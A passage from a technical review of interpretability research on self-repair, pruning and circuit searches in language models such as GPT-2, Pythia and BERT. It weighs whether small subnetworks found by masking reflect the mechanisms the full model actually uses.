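These results complicate the finding that larger models withstand moderate pruning better. On this task at least, their tolerance can't come from stronger self-repair, because they have less of it. Gupta and colleagues also saw self-repair decline with model size when they stored the retrieval heads' weights in fewer bits and when they removed half of the eligible heads. Pruning can also delete the components that would have made the repair, whereas ablating only the retrieval heads leaves them in place.

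### Why networks repair themselves

A language model never loses a head in normal use, so it's unclear why training would produce backups. Wang and colleagues suggested dropout as the cause. This training technique switches off random parts of a network, which favours networks that work without them. McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, so dropout isn't required, though it may still contribute to the backups in GPT-2. McGrath's group conjectured, but did not test, that training updates sometimes damage a component by accident, which would also favour networks that can work without it.

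Rushing and Nanda propose a different explanation, the iterative inference hypothesis, in which each layer refines a draft prediction already in the residual stream. Suppose the stream contains a signal that a name must be copied, and several heads can respond to that signal. The earliest one copies the name and cancels the signal. If a researcher ablates that head, the signal remains and a later head responds to it, so the model can compensate without needing a dedicated spare head.

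Some of Rushing and Nanda's evidence is consistent with this. When they gave the backup name movers the residual stream that the name movers normally receive, the backups began to copy names. On more varied text, the backups sometimes copied names without any ablation. But other heads, including those that attend to the previous token, did not appear to have backups, and Rushing and Nanda accept that many heads may not work this way.

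Gupta and colleagues suggest that smaller models develop suppression to correct an overshoot in the middle of the network. If so, the repair after ablation is a by-product. In the four smaller Pythia models, the preference for the right name rose above its final value mid-network and then fell, while in the two largest it was highest at the output. The overshoot and the suppression tended to grow together during training, but the researchers did not manipulate either one, so the cause remains uncertain.

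### A behaviour with no backup

Some behaviours do not survive the loss of their main components. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, studied how four models choose between living and non-living continuations. For example, "engineer" is a likely continuation of "The bridge was inspected by the", while "storm" makes more sense after "The bridge was flooded by the". They compared the average logits of roughly 400 to 450 nouns for people with those of a similar number of nouns for inanimate things, then ranked the connections between model components by their estimated importance to the preference for one group over the other.

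To test whether the highest-ranked connections were necessary, they replaced the signals on 20 of them with signals from the contrasting sentence. They scored the result from 0, where the model behaves as if it had read the contrasting sentence, to 1, where its behaviour is unchanged. The scores fell to between 0.014 and 0.056 in all four models. Replacing the signals on any other group of 20 they tried left a score of at least 0.58.

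Punzo and colleagues also looked for a backup circuit. They defined the original circuit as the smallest set of top-ranked connections they had tested that reproduced at least 85% of the behaviour. They then removed it and searched the rest of the network for a replacement. The best one scored 0.0004, compared with 0.056 when they removed only the top 20 connections.

This is strong evidence that self-repair is not universal. The replacement test let the rest of the network adjust, but almost nothing made up for the damage. In GPT-2 small, losing the three name movers lowered the score on the indirect object task by only 5%, while losing 20 connections removed almost all of the animacy preference. A result like this also supports the small-core argument. If a pruned model still shows the preference without retraining, it has probably kept the connections that produced it in the original,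 so studying the remaining connections could reveal the original mechanism.

The search does not rule out every kind of backup. Punzo and colleagues note that a backup could be spread over many connections, or appear only with different data or a different search objective. Their test also replaced the original signal with a misleading one, and a backup that responds to a missing signal might not respond to a wrong one. Some of the deleted connections also come very early in the network. The link from the input to the first MLP is among the most important, and several later mechanisms could depend on it. Deleting it would then disable them together. The name movers, by contrast, come near the end of their circuit, where other heads can still get the information they need.

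### Importance scores and small copies

Self-repair makes a component's ablation score depend on which other components are present. In the opening example, $a$ and $b$ each score 0 when deleted alone, so a method that scores every component once and deletes the lowest scorers could remove both. If the method recalculates the scores after deleting $a$, $b$ scores 1 and is kept. Another option is to average each component's score over all orders of deletion. Here, each component scores 0 if deleted first and 1 if deleted second, so its average is 0.5. With many components, there are far too many orders to test them all.

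Circuit researchers can often tolerate this distortion of the scores. Rushing and Nanda note that researchers mainly need to separate important components from unimportant ones, and that a few components usually matter far more than the rest. A large score can therefore still stand out after partial repair halves it. The distortion is a bigger problem when repair is nearly complete, as it was for the name movers, or when some components are repaired more than others. A ranking by total effect can then put a component with a backup below one that contributes less but has no backup.

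Because of redundancy, step 2 of the small-core argument does not follow in the sense that step 3 requires. The deleted weights may have been producing the behaviour before pruning, just as the lantern was supplying light before it was removed.

But each copy may still be small. The three name movers and eight backups in GPT-2 small make up less than 8% of its heads. If a model had ten parallel copies of the mechanism behind a behaviour, each using 1% of its weights, pruning could delete nine and keep the behaviour. The deleted copies would have been active, but an explanation of all ten would cover only a tenth of the model. If the copies worked in the same way, most of that explanation would apply to every copy.

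## Small subnetworks that reproduce a behaviour

Researchers can also look for a core directly by choosing one behaviour and searching a trained model for the fewest weights that produce it. These searches are the best evidence that a small core exists. In a billion-parameter model, one search found 1.4 million weights that can make simple next-token predictions with the rest of the network's layers switched off. If those weights are removed instead, the model can no longer write a sentence.

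### Learning a mask

Wanda and SparseGPT choose weights with a formula. A search for one behaviour usually learns the mask by training, much as Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro trained switches on attention heads. Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, did this for individual weights, using a method called continuous sparsification:

1. Freeze the model's weights and give each weight $i$ a score $m_i$, starting at 0.
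2. Turn the score into a mask value $M_i = \sigma(m_i/T)$ and multiply the weight by it. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, so every mask value starts at 0.5.
3. Run the masked model on text and adjust the scores to reduce a loss.
4. Lower the temperature $T$ slightly after each step, which pushes the mask values toward 0 or 1.
5. When almost all the values have settled, round them.

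At $T = 1$, scores of 0.5 and −0.5 give mask values of 0.62 and 0.38. At $T = 0.1$, the same scores give 0.993 and 0.007.

The loss has two parts:

$$\text{loss} = \mathrm{CE}(P,\, Q_M) + \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i M_i}{n}$$

The first term is the cross-entropy between the target probabilities $P$ and the masked model's probabilities $Q_M$, which measures how faithfully the subnetwork reproduces the behaviour. The second is the average mask value over all $n$ weights, which ends up equal to the fraction kept. If $\lambda = 100$, keeping another 1% of the weights is worthwhile only if it lowers the cross-entropy by more than 1. With $\lambda = 0$, most searches kept about half the weights, because keeping or removing the irrelevant ones did not change the loss.

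The surviving weights keep their original values, so retraining can't have rebuilt them. But the search for the subnetwork is also a kind of training, with one adjustable switch per weight, and the subnetwork it finds may produce the behaviour in a way the original network never did.

### A core for next-word statistics

Chang and Bergen searched eight Pythia and GPT-2 models, with up to a billion parameters, for small subnetworks that reproduce bigram predictions, which depend only on the current token. After "the", for example, a bigram model predicts whatever most often follows "the", regardless of the rest of the text.

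To score a subnetwork, they calculated its loss on each token of a text and correlated these losses with those of a true bigram model. The correlations were 0.961 to 0.987 for the best subnetworks and 0.58 to 0.74 for the full models. In small and large models alike, the correlation levelled off once the subnetwork had roughly 10 million weights, so the bigram subnetwork makes up a smaller share of a larger model.

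For closer study, Chang and Bergen chose sparser subnetworks that were nearly as accurate. The table's last column gives the share of each subnetwork that also appears in a subnetwork trained to imitate the full model.

| Model | Weights kept | Share of weights searched | Correlation with bigrams | Share also in the imitation subnetwork |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 7.2 million | 8.5% | 0.953 | 61.4% |
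| Pythia 1B | 1.4 million | 0.17% | 0.959 | 38.0% |
| GPT-2 small | 0.9 million | 1.1% | 0.952 | 14.3% |
| GPT-2 large | 0.7 million | 0.10% | 0.946 | 32.5% |

These shares leave out the embedding matrices, which turn tokens into vectors and vectors back into scores, and which the search left unpruned. In Pythia 1B these matrices hold about 200 million parameters, so the bigram predictor uses about a fifth of the model when they are included.

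More of the selected weights lie in the first MLP than in any other part of the network, and the full models also make a large change there. Chang and Bergen fitted a linear map from each layer's vectors to the final ones and measured how far it had to rotate them. In GPT-2 large, the first layer reduced the median rotation from 70.5 to 46.3 degrees, turning the vectors sharply from the current token toward the next one. The bigram subnetworks make a similar turn. Random subnetworks with the same number of weights in each part make a much smaller one, which suggests that the search found something the original model does.

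Chang and Bergen then deleted the bigram subnetwork from the full model. The loss rose sharply, and the model could only repeat a single token. Deleting a random subnetwork had almost no effect. This control matched the number and location of the deleted weights, but not their individual influence.

They also trained masks to reproduce the full model's own predictions, the usual aim of pruning. As they made these masks sparser, the surviving networks came to resemble a bigram model more than the original. In Pythia 1B, one such subnetwork kept 0.93% of the weights and included 38% of the bigram subnetwork, compared with about 2.5% expected by chance.

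These results support the idea that a small core of a language model captures next-word statistics, but that core lacks most of what makes the model useful. When asked to continue a sentence, the Pythia 1B subnetwork produced phrases such as "the best way to see the best way to the same time". A bigram predictor also could not solve the task about Mary and John, because it uses only the last word to predict the next.

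It is also unclear whether these weights predict bigrams in the full model. Chang and Bergen replaced all of Pythia 1B's weights except the embeddings with random numbers, and the search still found a subnetwork with a correlation of 0.986, compared with 0.987 in the trained model. Neither search penalised size, so the comparison doesn't show that a random network contains a *tiny* bigram predictor. Still, it shows that a high correlation alone is weak evidence of a real mechanism, and the case for one depends on the deletions, the rotations and the overlap.

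Chang and Bergen's results from different stages of training hint that the bigram weights also serve other purposes. In Pythia 1B, they estimated that 500,000 weights could reach a correlation of 0.949 after 4,000 training steps, but only 0.919 after 143,000. They suggest that the model had partly reused the bigram weights for subtler predictions. That reuse would help explain why deleting the weights does so much damage. Their position early in the network would also help explain it, because every later layer depends on them. The deletion shows that the weights are necessary for predicting text, which involves more than predicting bigrams. Chang and Bergen allow that other weights might reproduce the same predictions, and they do not claim that the full model makes a bigram prediction at some early layer and then refines it.

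### Models trained to be sparse

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They kept every weight at the start, then steadily reduced the number they kept, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero at the end. The models also had a separate, dense table of bigram scores, so the sparse weights did not have to store the statistics that Chang and Bergen's subnetworks supply.

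The researchers wrote 20 tasks, each with two possible next tokens. In one, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they again kept the weights fixed and learned a second mask, this time over nodes. A node is a neuron, one number inside an attention head, or a place where a layer reads or writes one entry of the residual stream. The loss combined errors on the task with a penalty for each node kept. They looked for the smallest circuit with a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% for the correct token.

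The researchers pruned by mean ablation, which fixes a deleted node at its average value over the training text. To test sufficiency, they ablated every node outside the circuit and checked that the circuit could still do the task. To test necessity, they ablated only the nodes inside the circuit, and performance on the task collapsed. On average, circuits in the sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many connections as circuits in a dense model with the same overall loss.

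### Two circuits in a sparse model

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. It works as follows:

1. Two neurons in the first MLP respond to the opening quotation mark. One produces a signal that is positive for either kind of mark. The other produces a signal that is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. At the end of the string, an attention head looks for the opening mark. It multiplies a number at the current position (the query) by a number at each earlier position (the key) to find which position is relevant. The query is constant and the key is the first signal, so the head attends mainly to the opening mark.
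3. The head copies the second signal (the value) to the current position. A positive value favours a double closing mark and a negative value favours a single one.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the query is 4 and the key is 1 at the opening mark and 0 at ten other tokens. Softmax then gives the opening mark $e^4/(e^4 + 10)$, or about 85%, of the head's attention. If the value is 1 for a double mark, −1 for a single mark and 0 elsewhere, the head outputs about 0.85 for a double mark and −0.85 for a single mark, which is enough to tell them apart.

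A second circuit determines whether the model closes a Python list with one bracket or two. One head averages an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a list inside another list. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, so the model closes both lists. Two among 20 tokens give 0.1, so it wrongly closes only one.

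Gao and colleagues found this mistake in the unpruned model, which failed on long nested lists. They could also make a model close two lists when there was only one by putting an extra bracket in an earlier comment. This is stronger evidence than a low task loss because the explanation predicted errors in the original model on inputs not used in the pruning.

Even these models contain redundancy. To get a short description of the bracket circuit, the researchers removed a layer that mostly amplified an earlier layer's signal, then strengthened the earlier signal to compensate. The short description leaves out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons. The quotation-mark circuit uses 9 of the 41 connections between its four main components and the rest of the network, so the explanation covers only what those components do in this task.

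### Circuits that the original model did not use

Learning a mask can produce a misleading circuit even in a sparse model. Drori (2026), in *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, trained similar models on short stories and mostly confirmed that sparse models have smaller circuits. He then pruned one for a nonsense task, in which the right next word was "is" after a sentence about a male character and "when" after one about a female character. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was more than 95% accurate, whereas the ordinary task of choosing "he" or "she" needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss. The nonsense task was therefore harder, but the search still built a mechanism for it.

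Circuits for sensible tasks could also work differently from the original model. In one task, a sentence names two people and the model has to choose the pronoun for the first. Drori pruned only on sentences that named one man and one woman, where choosing the opposite of the second person's gender also gives the right answer. On sentences with two people of the same gender, the full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81%. Many of the pruned circuits gave it a probability near zero, so they were using this shortcut, which the original model can't have relied on.

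Drori blames the pruning method for these failures and leaves open whether sparse training is worthwhile. He set deleted nodes to zero because this usually gave smaller circuits, but he suspects that mean ablation, which sets them to their average values, would have been more faithful. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that mean ablation is an imperfect test. Stricter tests vary the values of the deleted parts instead of fixing them.

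### Why sparse training supports a stronger claim

A model trained to be sparse has no deleted weights to account for, because its nonzero weights learned to work without the others. Step 3 of the small-core argument is therefore true of the whole sparse model by construction. It becomes doubtful only when researchers prune the model further to isolate a circuit for one task.

A model trained to be sparse is a different network from a dense model of the same quality. A dense model can spread a concept over many neurons and use each neuron for many concepts, which is called superposition. Sparse training makes this harder because each neuron can have only a few connections. The simple circuits found in sparse models may therefore result from this constraint, and a dense model might solve the same task in another way.

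A comparison of individual weights shows how different the two kinds of model can be. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, deleted one MLP weight at a time and had a language model write a short rule describing when the weight mattered, such as "near verbs of speech". They then restored the weight only where the rule applied and calculated

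$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{CE}_{\text{rule}} - \mathrm{CE}_{\text{original}}}{\mathrm{CE}_{\text{deleted}} - \mathrm{CE}_{\text{original}}}$$

where each CE is the model's average loss. If deleting a weight raises the loss by 0.010, and restoring it under the rule leaves a rise of 0.002, the recovery is 80%. A rule passed if it recovered at least 75% and the opposite rule recovered at most 25%. It also had to apply to no more than half the tokens and keep working on new text.

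In two models trained on the same stories, 9.6% of the sparse model's nonzero weights had a reliable rule, compared with 1.5% of the dense model's. The share was 15% in one of Gao and colleagues' sparse models and 0.4% in Pythia-70M, an ordinary model. So sparse training helps a lot, but even in the best case 85% of the nonzero weights had no short rule that passed the test.

Some evidence suggests that sparse and dense models share mechanisms. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate between their internal vectors. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, which then became much more likely to close with a single mark. A second experiment, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. Both experiments used simple tasks and the same four-layer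 dense model, which the sparse model had been trained to match. Sparse and dense models also tend to have high losses on the same tokens. The correlation between their losses is 0.93, about the same as between two dense models, but different mechanisms could produce this similarity in behaviour.

Sparse models need so much computing power that developers are unlikely to switch to them. Gao and colleagues estimate that training or running one takes 100 to 1,000 times as much as a dense model of similar ability. They also have not managed to scale sparse models beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits easy to interpret.

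### Skills spread over shared neurons

If an ordinary model kept each skill in its own set of neurons, an engineer could extract one skill by deleting all the other neurons. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, tried this first on small networks with two artificial skills. Each skill involved reporting whether a particular set of nine bits contained an odd or even number of 1s. Other input bits indicated which skill to use.

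The researchers deleted the neurons that mattered least to the first skill, and accuracy on that skill soon fell. A thousand more training steps, too few to learn the skill from scratch, could restore it, so the surviving neurons had kept part of the mechanism. But even after the researchers pruned as much as they could without losing the first skill, a little training often brought back part of the second, because the two skills shared neurons. How much they shared varied with the network's random starting point, and in some networks the skills separated well.

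Michaud and colleagues could separate the skills by training the network again before pruning it. They trained on the first skill only and added a penalty called the group lasso:

$$R(\theta) = \sum_g \sqrt{\sum_{i \in g} \theta_i^2}$$

Each group $g$ contains all the weights of one neuron. Two weights of 3 and 4 add $\sqrt{9 + 16} = 5$ to the penalty if they belong to the same neuron, but $3 + 4 = 7$ if they belong to different ones. Training with this penalty therefore tends to produce a network that uses a few neurons heavily and has zero weights in the rest. After this training, the researchers could delete more neurons without losing the first skill, and could no longer recover the second. As with sparse training, the penalty created the separation between the skills, so the separation doesn't show how the original network was organised.

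They also pruned MLP neurons from Llama-3.2-1B, a small Meta model, to make a model specialised in Python code. Deleting the neurons with the least estimated effect on Python raised the loss quickly, but further training on Python reversed much of the damage. After a moderate amount of this training, models that had lost random neurons did just as well, so the estimates had not identified a set of "Python neurons" worth preserving.

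The further training may have hidden an advantage that the scores gave early on, and Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that a better pruning method might separate skills more cleanly. Their method deletes whole neurons, each with thousands of weights, whereas Chang and Bergen's masks can keep one weight of a neuron and delete another. The Llama result is therefore stronger evidence against a Python core made of whole neurons than against one made of individual weights.

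## Different subnetworks that perform the same task

A search for the smallest subnetwork returns one result, which researchers often call "the circuit" for the task. But a search from a different random starting point may return a different subnetwork, and a search that avoids the first may find a second that works just as well. Step 3 of the small-core argument requires the subnetwork to be the part that carries out the behaviour in the full model, and there would then be no better reason to pick one than the other.

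### Searching for a second subnetwork

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for such alternatives in GPT-2 small. They treated the model as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLPs, with about 32,500 connections that carry one component's output to a later component's input. Their search leaves the weights alone and learns a switch for each connection, much as Chang and Bergen learned one for each weight. A connection that is switched off delivers zero. The search minimises

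$$F + \lambda_s S + \lambda_c C + \lambda_o O$$

where each $\lambda$ sets how much its term counts. The term $F$ penalises errors on the task, and $S$ penalises every connection that stays on. The term $C$ favours subnetworks whose removal leaves the rest of the model unable to do the task. The last term, a penalty for overlap, is new:

$$O = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e \in R}\sigma(l_e)$$

Here $E$ is the set of all connections, $R$ is the set that an earlier search selected, and $\sigma(l_e)$ is close to 1 if connection $e$ is likely to stay on. The term $S$ is the same sum taken over all of $E$, so a new connection adds a penalty of $\lambda_s$ and a reused one adds $\lambda_s + \lambda_o$. If $\lambda_s$ were 1 and $\lambda_o$ were 4, reusing one connection would add the same penalty as including five new ones.

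The table shows two subnetworks that Chen and colleagues found for the indirect object task, in which the model has to choose between two names.

| | Subnetwork A | Subnetwork B |
|---|---|---|
| Connections | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Share of all connections | 3.56% | 3.97% |
| Accuracy on its own | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the model without it | 46.2% | 45.8% |

A and B share 96 connections, or 4.1% of the 2,351 that appear in either. Chen and colleagues describe this as close to chance. The overlap is very small, but it is about double the 46 connections, or 1.9%, that two random sets of these sizes would share. The overlap in components is much larger, at 64.2%, so A and B mostly connect the same heads and MLPs in different ways. Without the penalty, two searches from different random starting points found subnetworks that shared 18.5% of their connections. On eight other tests of grammar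 and Python code, the penalised search again found pairs with at least 91% accuracy and no more than 11% overlap.

Chen and colleagues distinguish these pairs from backup mechanisms, which do little until a researcher disables the main mechanism. They think subnetworks A and B are both active in the intact model. Their accuracy tests can't establish this, because each test switches off everything outside one subnetwork and so doesn't measure what that subnetwork contributes when the whole model runs.

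The removal test is also evidence against two independent mechanisms. Deleting A leaves 1,193 of B's 1,289 connections in place, yet the model then does no better than guessing. Some of the 96 connections that A and B share may be essential, or B may work only when the rest of the network, including components that favour the wrong name, is switched off.

### Three connections that almost suffice

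Chen and colleagues ran the search 20 times with the overlap penalty. The subnetworks averaged 929 connections and 99.6% accuracy. Together they used 7,382 different connections, but only 11 appeared in all 20 subnetworks, compared with 20 connections when the search was run without the penalty. Chen and colleagues conclude that repeated searches do not converge on a common core.

The 11 shared connections are stronger evidence for a core than this conclusion implies. Twenty random subnetworks of the same size would almost certainly have no connection in common, and these 11 score over 90% on their own. Chen and colleagues tried every subset of the 11 and found three connections that score 86.7%. They form a single path from the input to the first MLP, then to the value input of an attention head in the eleventh of 12 layers, then to the output.

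| Removed from the full model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% |
| Any one of the three | 99.8–99.9% |
| Any two of the three | 31.3–31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

The behaviour can survive the loss of any one of the three connections, but removing any two breaks it. When Chen and colleagues removed all three from the subnetworks they had already found, average accuracy fell to 52.3%. They then searched again with all three excluded, and found no subnetwork with more than 80% accuracy until they split the sentences into two groups by the order of the names. They take this as evidence that the path is not essential, but the split also makes the task easier. In one group the right answer is always the first name mentioned, and in the other always the second, so a subnetwork could succeed without detecting which name is repeated.

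The three-connection path probably relies on a shortcut too. Its attention head receives nothing through its query and key inputs, so it can't pick out relevant words and averages over the whole text. The wrong name appears twice and the right name once. If the head lowers the score of every word it reads, it lowers the wrong name's score more. Wang and colleagues had found that this head lowers the right name's score in the intact model, so the three connections seem to get the right answer from a component that normally makes that answer less likely.

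### How many subsets can give the same answer

Chen and colleagues use a counting argument to explain why so many subnetworks can perform the same task. Suppose five connections add 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 to the right name's lead, and a lead of 5 is enough for a reliable answer. The fifth connection is enough alone, as are the first and fourth together, and the second and third together. These three sets share no connections. In the full model all five connections contribute, for a lead of 15, so an explanation of any one set would account for a third of the lead.

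Their proof extends this idea to a whole test set:

1. Assume that each connection adds a fixed amount to each of the $D$ scores recorded across the test prompts, so that the effect of a subnetwork is the sum of its connections' contributions.
2. Divide the possible sums into cells of width $\delta$. If a subnetwork has $s$ connections and none adds more than $B$ to any score, there are at most $\left(\lceil 2sB/\delta \rceil + 1\right)^D$ cells.
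3. Count the ways to choose $s$ connections from $E$, which is now their total number. If $\binom{E}{s}$ is larger than the number of cells, at least two subnetworks fall in the same cell and give nearly the same scores. If it is larger by a wide enough margin, some such pair also has little overlap.
4. If the right answer leads by more than twice the remaining difference in scores, both subnetworks give that answer.

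Counting shows only that two subnetworks fall in the same cell and so agree with each other. In the last step, Chen and colleagues assume that both also agree with the full model. The condition in step 3 is also hard to meet. The proof counts 13 connections in each layer, or 156 in GPT-2 small, which allows at most $2^{156}$ subsets. Each recorded score at least doubles the number of cells, so the guarantee fails if a test records more than 156 scores. (The experiments use a finer graph with many more subsets.) The proof shows how duplicates could arise, but the evidence that GPT-2 contains them comes from the experiments.

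### Different circuits with a shared core

Two circuits can also use different connections to perform the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested whether structural differences between circuits reflect different mechanisms. (Niu is an author of both papers.) In their copying task, the model reads five words, a sixth, ten unrelated words and the first five again, and then has to produce the sixth.

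The researchers drew the words from four frequency bands, ranging from rarer to very common, and added a fifth condition that mixed all four. They made three sets of texts for each condition and used each set to search five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits. Their search method, ACDC, tests one connection at a time. It replaces the connection's signal with the signal from a text in which the repeated words are random, and deletes the connection if the model's predictions barely change.

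The circuits varied a great deal. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from different word-frequency bands shared 36.6% of their connections on average, and circuits from the same band shared 38.5%, so word frequency explained little of the variation.

The circuits were much closer in performance. A circuit found on one set of texts did almost equally well on another set from the same band. Connections that appeared in only one band's circuits raised accuracy on the other bands by 81% to 97% as much as on their own band. Circuits did not always transfer fully between bands. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits for rarer words scored 92.1% on common words, while circuits for common words scored 71.7% on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this gap to the larger size of the circuits for rarer words.

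A shared core, made up of connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions, recovered at least 99% of circuit performance in every model above 70 million parameters. Connections found in all five conditions recovered much less: 67% of circuit accuracy in Pythia-160M and only 14% in Pythia-1.4B. This gap could arise if a model can carry out a step through either of two connections, because neither may appear in every circuit, but at least one may appear in most.

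The connections shared by every circuit include most of a known copying mechanism, in which some heads record which word came before each position and others use that record to find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy the word that followed it. In Pythia-1.4B, these shared connections alone scored about 12%. Restoring every outgoing connection of the same components raised the score to about 97%. The circuits therefore overlap much more in their components than in their connections.

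Bayat Makou and colleagues checked that their tests could detect a real difference by training small transformers to follow two rules. The first token determined whether the model had to copy from the prompt or answer from a memorised table. Separate ablations confirmed that the rules relied on different components in six of the models. In those models, connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. A smaller experiment on choosing between "is" and "are" repeated the main result, with transfer of 94% to 99%.

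A further test swapped the residual stream at the last position between texts from different bands. In models above 70 million parameters, the output followed the swapped-in text at least 94% of the time. The swaps worked best late in the network, where the model may already have computed the answer. They therefore show that the model stores the answer in the same form across bands, but not that it computes the answer by a common mechanism.

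### Whether the two results conflict

| | Chen and colleagues | Bayat Makou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main models | GPT-2 small | five Pythia models |
| Main task | choose between two names | predict the right word from the whole vocabulary |
| Search | learned switches, with a penalty for overlap | one connection at a time, with no such penalty |
| Signal on deleted connections | zero | taken from an altered text |
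| What the search preserves | the right choice | the full model's predictions |
| Overlap between circuits | 4.1% for the pair above | 37% to 76% on average between bands |

Both papers show that a search can find many different sets of connections that do the same task, so researchers can't treat any one set as the model's only mechanism. They disagree about what the differences between the sets mean. Chen and colleagues take different connections, spread differently across the layers, as evidence of different mechanisms, but Bayat Makou and colleagues found that inference unsafe.

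Much of the gap in overlap probably comes from the scoring. A subnetwork that only has to choose between two names can get half the answers right by guessing, and it can succeed while giving both names almost no probability. It is far less likely to succeed by chance when it has to predict the right word from the whole vocabulary.

Chen and colleagues' own results support this explanation. They ran another method, Edge Pruning, on the indirect object task. The least similar circuits overlapped by 6.4% when they only had to favour the right name, and by 34% when they had to match the full model's predictions for every token. They suggest that the stricter search keeps connections irrelevant to the task. That may be true, but matching every prediction also makes shortcuts harder to use.

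Neither study is conclusive. Bayat Makou and colleagues did not penalise overlap between circuits, so the models may contain other copying circuits that the search was not designed to find. The circuits they found also depend on background signals from the altered text. In models with at least 410 million parameters, accuracy fell to near chance when the deleted connections carried zero instead of these signals, so these circuits are not sufficient in the strict sense that Chen and colleagues use.

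Bayat Makou and colleagues acknowledge that their results can't distinguish parallel mechanisms in the model from different descriptions of one mechanism. Researchers could test Chen and colleagues' two subnetworks, A and B, on new kinds of sentences, such as those with three names. If A and B made different mistakes, they would be working differently.

The shared core still makes it more feasible to explain a model through a small part of it. The circuits in Pythia-1.4B used about 2.8% of its connections, and explaining the connections that most of these circuits share would cover nearly all of their performance. Researchers have to repeat the search to find that core, because they can't tell from a single circuit which of its connections are interchangeable.

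### Random subnetworks of BERT

Researchers met a similar problem earlier with subnetworks they retrained. Frankle and Carbin's lottery ticket hypothesis (2019) holds that an untrained network contains a subnetwork, called a "winning ticket", that can match the full network when trained alone from the same initial weights. *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning* (Prasanna, Rogers and Rumshisky, 2020) tested a version of this idea on BERT, which was already trained on a large body of text.

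They trained BERT on nine language tasks and pruned it for each one, stopping before the score fell below 90% of the full model's. They deleted individual weights in one set of experiments and whole heads and MLPs in another. They compared the surviving subnetwork with a random one of the same size and with a "bad" one made mostly of rejected parts. They then reset each subnetwork to BERT's original weights and trained it on the task again.

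When Prasanna and colleagues pruned heads and MLPs from BERT, random subnetworks mostly did as well as selected ones after retraining. Even subnetworks built from the rejected parts averaged 0.67 across the tasks, about the same as older recurrent networks and 15 points above a randomly initialized BERT of the same size. The rejected parts therefore held useful information, which is evidence against their being unused. The selected heads also varied widely between training runs on the same task.

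The choice of subnetwork mattered more when they pruned individual weights. Random subnetworks did worse than selected ones, and the "bad" subnetworks averaged only 0.51. Most of the subnetworks also kept more than half of the model, so a random sample would include many of the selected parts. *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Pre-trained BERT Networks* (2020) tested a wider range of sparsities and found that random pruning came close to selective pruning only when it removed 10% to 20% of the weights, if at all.

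Even when it matters which weights are kept, many different selections may work. In *How many winning tickets are there in one DNN?*, Grosse and Backes (2020) trained a network five times from the same initial weights and found a different winning ticket each time. The tickets overlapped about as much as expected by chance. More recent work on pruning language models fits both points. Michaud and colleagues found that selected neurons had no lasting advantage after moderate retraining, while Jang and colleagues found that the choice of weights still mattered at 99% sparsity.

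All these results depend on retraining. Searches that leave the weights unchanged avoid that problem, but they have a similar one.

### Masks that make untrained networks work

A well-chosen mask can make up for weights that were never trained. Suppose a network needs to multiply an input by 0.5, and three random connections multiply it by 0.9, −0.4 and 0.2. Deleting the third leaves a total of 0.5, with the other two weights unchanged. A network with millions of connections offers far more combinations to search.

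*What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019) showed that this works in practice. Its method, edge-popup, learns which connections to keep in an untrained network and never changes their weights. When the random network was wide and deep enough, its subnetworks classified images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, as well as a fully trained dense network did. In *Slot Machines* (2021), the search chose among eight fixed random values for each connection, and the resulting six-layer network classified the same images better than a conventionally trained one.

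Later work extended the result to language. In *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?* (2021), Shen, Yao and colleagues built a translation model from a single layer of random weights, applying a different mask each time they reused the layer. The model scored 29.45 and 17.29 on two translation benchmarks in BLEU, a measure of how closely a translation matches human ones. With word vectors from a trained model, it scored 34.14 and 25.24, or 98% and 92% of the scores of trained transformers. These higher scores depend partly on what the trained vectors already contained.

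A subnetwork's success therefore doesn't show that the original network performed the task in that way, or at all. To find out how much the search contributed, researchers can run it again on a network with the same architecture and random weights. This control should use the same training examples, scoring and size limit, and the final test should use new examples. If the random network yields an equally accurate subnetwork of the same size, accuracy is no evidence of a mechanism in the trained model. If the random network's subnetwork is much less accurate, the trained weights must have contributed something, although the search may still have combined them in a new way.

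Chang and Bergen ran a control of this kind for their bigram subnetworks, but without the limit on size. Bayat Makou and colleagues instead compared each circuit with 100 random sets of connections from the same trained model, and the circuit outperformed all of them. This comparison shows that the choice of connections matters, but not how much of the behaviour the search created, because the random sets were chosen without a search.

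The risk also depends on how many switches a search can set. Chang and Bergen's search could set about 85 million in Pythia 160M. Chen and colleagues' search could set only 32,500, so it had far less freedom to build something new. But choosing between two names is also an easy task. Chen and colleagues do not report searching an untrained GPT-2, so we don't know how often their method would find a subnetwork there that picks the right name.

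## How much of the network each input uses

Researchers studying circuits try to find one subnetwork that handles every example of a task. A model could instead use different small parts of itself on different inputs. Most of the network would then be idle on any given input, but no one small part would handle them all.

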